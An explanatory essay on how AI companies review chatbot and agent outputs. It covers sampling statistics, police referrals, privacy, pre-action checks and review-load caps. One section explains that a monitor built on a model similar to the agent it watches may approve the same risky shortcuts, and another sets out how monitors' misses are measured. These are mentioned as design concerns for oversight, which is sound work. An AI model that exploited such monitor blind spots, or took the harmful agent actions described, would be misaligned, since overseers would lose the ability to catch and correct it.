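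OpenAI has since said that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Without knowing how many accounts reviewers considered or how many referrals the police found credible, readers can't tell from this figure whether the new criteria are too loose or still too strict. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027.

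Referrals are far more common where the decision is easier. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Software can match many abuse images against known ones, and the law requires companies to report them. Reviewers have no database they can check to learn whether someone who describes a shooting is writing a novel.

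### A billion outputs and a thousand reviewers

OpenAI doesn't publish enough figures to calculate its review rate, so this example uses an invented service that produces a billion outputs a day. It has 1,000 reviewers on duty each day, and each makes 800 decisions, so they can review 800,000 outputs, or 0.08%. If one output in 10,000 breaks a serious rule, there are 100,000 violations a day, and reviewers who picked outputs at random would find about 80 of them.

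The company instead gives reviewers the 700,000 outputs that its software ranks highest and keeps the other 100,000 reviews for a random sample of all outputs. Assume that 5% of those 700,000 are violations.

| | Ranked cases | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations found a day | 35,000 | about 10 |
| What the company learns | Which outputs and accounts to act on, and how often the software's flags are right | How many violations there are in total, and what share of them the ranking misses |
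| What stays hidden | Violations that the software ranks low | Very rare harms, and nearly all individual cases |

If the company reviewed only the ranked cases, it would know that it finds 35,000 violations a day, but not what share of the total that is. It can estimate the total from the random sample. Ten violations in one day's sample of 100,000 outputs, give or take six, imply a total of between 40,000 and 160,000 a day. After 30 days the sample contains about 300 violations, and the range narrows to between 89,000 and 111,000. The company can also check how many of those 300 were among the ranked cases. If 105 were, coverage is about 35%, give or take five percentage points.

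The company misses few extra violations by reviewing the sample instead of the next 100,000 outputs in the ranking, which would be less suspicious than those above them. If 1% of them broke the rules, reviewing them would find another 1,000 violations and raise coverage from 35% to 36%. By giving up that percentage point, the company learns that it misses the other 64% of violations. It also gets training labels for kinds of output that the software never ranks highly, which reduces the problem of selective sampling.

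Random sampling is of little use against the rarest harms. By the rule of three, if a day's sample contains no cases of a harm, there could still be up to 30,000 a day. A month with no cases in the samples lowers that limit to 1,000 a day. If one output a day helped somebody build a biological weapon, the sample would include such an output about once in 27 years. For such harms, the company has to rely on targeted searches, testing models before release, and blocking whole subjects.

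The reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly labeled one harmless output in 10,000 as a violation, the estimated total would double. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent violation in the sample. This would add little work, because there would be only about 20 a day even at that error rate.

### What AI services share with platforms

When violations are rare, flags are unreliable for both kinds of company. If the invented service had a classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs, it would correctly flag 90,000 outputs a day and wrongly flag about 10 million. Its precision would be under 1%, compared with 21% for an equally accurate classifier looking for a violation 30 times as common. Reviewers with time for 700,000 ranked cases would never see 93% of the flagged outputs, so the order of the queue would matter even more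 than it does at Facebook.

The choice of denominator is easy to abuse. One dangerous answer in a conversation with 200 answers is 0.5% of the outputs, but it makes the whole conversation a violation. A company that counts outputs will report a much lower rate than one that counts conversations or users, even if their services are equally safe.

Chat reviewers probably experience strain as social media moderators do, although nobody has published a survey of chat reviewers. At the hypothetical service, each reviewer would see about 35 serious violations a day, because ranking concentrates disturbing material. One person in the Pulitzer Center's story felt that she read other people's diaries for a living. A chat reviewer may have to read for an hour as somebody approaches suicide and then learn that it happened last week, whereas a reviewer of posts may see a picture of a suicide for a few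 seconds.

European law already treats AI services and social media partly alike. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, published under the Digital Services Act, covers both ChatGPT and the company's developer forum, where people post messages to each other. But the figures the law requires are not necessarily meaningful for both.

### Private conversations and single readers

A chat with an AI service usually has only one human participant. If the chatbot gives that person something harmful that they wanted, nobody else is there to report it. Social media platforms have this problem in closed groups, but with chatbots it is the normal case. User reports, trusted flaggers and appeals by victims alert these platforms to many violations that software missed, but they can do little to help find harmful chatbot outputs.

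What OpenAI finds depends heavily on what it looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how the company failed to see the scale of disturbing conversations in which ChatGPT offered to help users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for distress. A random sample might have revealed the problem earlier, since it doesn't require anyone to name a harm in advance, although reviewers would still have had to recognize the harm when they read it.

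Views are also a poor measure of the harm a chatbot's answer can do. On Twitter a small share of the hateful tweets drew most of the engagement, but a chatbot's answer normally has one reader, whether it contains a rude joke or instructions for a poison. An AI company therefore has to rank answers by severity and likelihood alone, without virality, and these are harder to measure than views.

Each reviewer's decision also applies to fewer outputs than on social media, because matching software is of little use on answers that a chatbot mostly writes afresh. If a small number of users cause much of the harm, the company can make a decision go further by acting on their accounts. But a person can easily get around this by using a second account, as happened in Tumbler Ridge.

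### Long conversations

OpenAI says some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations, because each message looks harmless alone. A reviewer can't judge such a case in 36 seconds. A conversation with 200 messages of 150 words each is 30,000 words long and takes about two hours to read at an ordinary pace. The 1,000 reviewers could review 4,000 of these a day, compared with 800,000 short outputs.

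Software can shorten the task by summarizing earlier conversations. OpenAI uses such summaries to help ChatGPT respond to people who may be in danger. In OpenAI's tests, they raised the share of safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Reviewers who worked from similar summaries would save a great deal of time, but some would decide cases based on something the user never wrote. The average score doesn't show how often that would happen. Reviewers could read the original messages before banning a user or referring one to the police, when a mistake matters most.

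### Actions that can't be undone

Deleting a post after four hours still protects everybody who would have seen it later. When an AI agent sends money, deletes files or emails a customer's records to the wrong person, most of the harm may be done within a second. OpenAI's March 2026 system for coding agents examined sessions after they ended, so reviewers could stop an agent from repeating a harmful action but couldn't prevent the first incident.

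Reviewing such actions quickly afterward does not replace checking them beforehand. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously and work in whatever apps a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Such a check can cover every action only if software does it, so its reliability depends on how good the software is.

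### Models that screen similar models

On a social platform, the people who write posts and the software that screens them make different kinds of mistakes. An AI company, however, may use one language model to screen another. OpenAI built its monitor for coding agents on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its own models, and the agents presumably ran on similar ones. If both models learned from the same data that a risky shortcut is normal practice, the agent will take the shortcut and the monitor will approve it. Models that review social media posts can also share errors, but those errors affect only the screening, whereas here the same fault can both cause a violation and hide it.

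Adding layers of automated screening helps only to the extent that the layers fail on different cases. OpenAI's probes use signals inside the model and not just its words, so they may catch things that a second model reading the text would miss. Finding out requires people to label a random sample of sessions that all the layers passed, without being told the layers' results. The one case in 20,000 that reached OpenAI's staff in the months up to March 2026 couldn't be used for this test, because the software had chosen which sessions they saw.

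### Privacy and the cost of looking

People who post on Facebook or X expect strangers to read at least some of their posts, whereas people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In the hypothetical design, reviewers would read 100,000 randomly chosen outputs every day, of which about 99,990 would break no rule. The random sample, which is used to measure what the software misses, is therefore the part of the procedure that intrudes most on innocent people.

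A company can reduce the intrusion by removing names, showing reviewers only as much of the conversation as they need, and keeping the sample small. It could ask users for permission, but people who plan to hurt someone would refuse more often, and the estimate would be too low. OpenAI says it limits its reviewers' access to user information and has them work in secure systems. In the EU, a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court requires the company that collects personal data to tell users who will receive it. Constantin applies this ruling to OpenAI's contractors.

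The law may also discourage companies from looking. 정 points out a paradox in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. A company that actively searches for dangerous conversations may appear to control the risk, and so bear more liability than one that never looked. If it then gives a conversation to the police, it may face a claim for breach of privacy. The column recommends that companies decide in advance who makes such decisions and by what criteria, and keep records that nobody can alter. That would help a court judge the decision, but it wouldn't remove the incentive not to look. A legal duty to search would remove that incentive, but it would also mean that even more conversations are read.

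### Where AI companies have the advantage

An AI company produces the outputs itself, and this gives it three options that platforms mostly lack.

An AI company can hold an output before anyone receives it. A social media platform could also delay posts, but its users expect to publish at once, and a delay of even a few minutes would spoil a live conversation. The same delay would spoil an ordinary chat with an AI, but someone whose agent is about to transfer $20,000 may be glad to wait three minutes. The company can therefore choose which outputs to hold based on their possible consequences. It will still hold many harmless ones, and at 5% precision, 19 of every 20 people made to wait would have done nothing wrong.

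An AI service can keep a complete log of an agent's work, including each command, each file it opened and some of its reasoning. Moderators on a social media platform can see a threat, but not what its author did before writing it.

A company can also screen its log again when its criteria change. When OpenAI changed its criteria for referrals, it could in principle have applied the new ones to every account it had banned in the past year. O'Leary's statement that the company would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account shows that the new criteria can lead to a different decision. Platforms rescreen images this way, and a language model can rescreen old conversations in a few hours. Computing cost limits this, and so does privacy, because the company can screen only the chats it has kept, and users have good reasons to want theirs deleted.

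Unlike Meta, which can't retrain its users, an AI company can also change the model that produces the violations. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. The company also said it was working on ways to intervene automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. The limit on detail applies to every conversation and needs no reviewer, but it also affects historians and worried parents, much as a low threshold for removal affects harmless posts.

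### Capping what reviewers have to read

A different response to limited capacity is to admit less work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI now lets people submit far more. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

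The argument starts from a simple condition. If *V* is the number of submissions, *L* the time needed to review each one properly and *C* the reviewers' available time, then real review is possible only when

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

When reviewers have more items than they can handle, they either leave some unread or spend less time on each. Naito cites evidence from patent examination on the effects of spending less time. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were weaker.

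If the load keeps growing by a constant percentage, hiring only delays the point at which reviewers fall behind. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the staff delays it by ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect. If capacity stays fixed, cutting the growth rate from 30% to 15% almost doubles the time left before reviewers fall behind.

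Under the proposed cap, an institution would estimate how long each submission takes to review from things it can count, such as pages, claims and references. It would admit submissions until they filled the reviewers' time. Nobody would judge the content at this stage, because an AI judge might be wrong and a human one would use up the time the cap is meant to protect. People could submit more by another route, such as accepting a waiting period tied to their verified identity. In simulations, the design kept load within capacity for a median of three years longer than strengthening review alone. In most runs, the advantage disappeared if the effect on load wore off within about six years. The simulations used assumed values, so they show how the proposal might behave, not how well it would work.

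Naito limits the argument to fields where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish that an output is correct, a person or organization is accountable for mistakes, and anyone can submit. Ordinary chats don't fit well, because most can do little harm and no company promises to have a person review each one. If the invented service capped its outputs at the 800,000 its reviewers can read, it would have to refuse 99.92% of requests.

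Naito answers the objection that companies can simply hire more reviewers by arguing that hiring grows at best by a constant number each year, while load can grow by a constant percentage. That is too pessimistic for a service that earns money from use. At $20 an hour, 1,000 reviewers on duty every day cost about $58 million a year, or less than two hundredths of a cent per output. A growing company could therefore afford to keep reviewing 0.08% of its outputs, though reviewing all of them would cost about $73 billion a year. In Naito's own formulas, a staff that grows as fast as the load never falls behind.

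Another objection is that AI can check AI. Naito replies that somebody must then verify the checker, and that a person who approves its results without verifying it certifies work nobody has reviewed. Naito is right about unverified checkers, but a person can use a random sample to measure how often a checker fails, without reading everything it has passed, at least for harms common enough to appear in the sample.

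Naito also doesn't accept that human oversight can be nominal if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. The number of failures can rise while the error rate falls. If a model made 13% fewer mistakes per output, as Meta reports for its moderation models, but the number of outputs doubled, there would be 74% more mistakes. This matters most for harms that society can't tolerate even a few times a year.

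A cap fits AI services best where a person has to approve an agent's action before it happens. If each approval takes six minutes, 1,000 reviewers can handle 80,000 a day. A company that let its agents request 100,000 a day would add 20,000 to its backlog every day, putting pressure on reviewers to approve faster. It could instead admit about 77,000, which leaves enough spare time to keep waits short, and tell users that further high-risk actions must wait until the next day. Unlike a social platform, which can't ask people to commit fewer violations, the company can decide how many high-risk actions its agents may attempt in a day.
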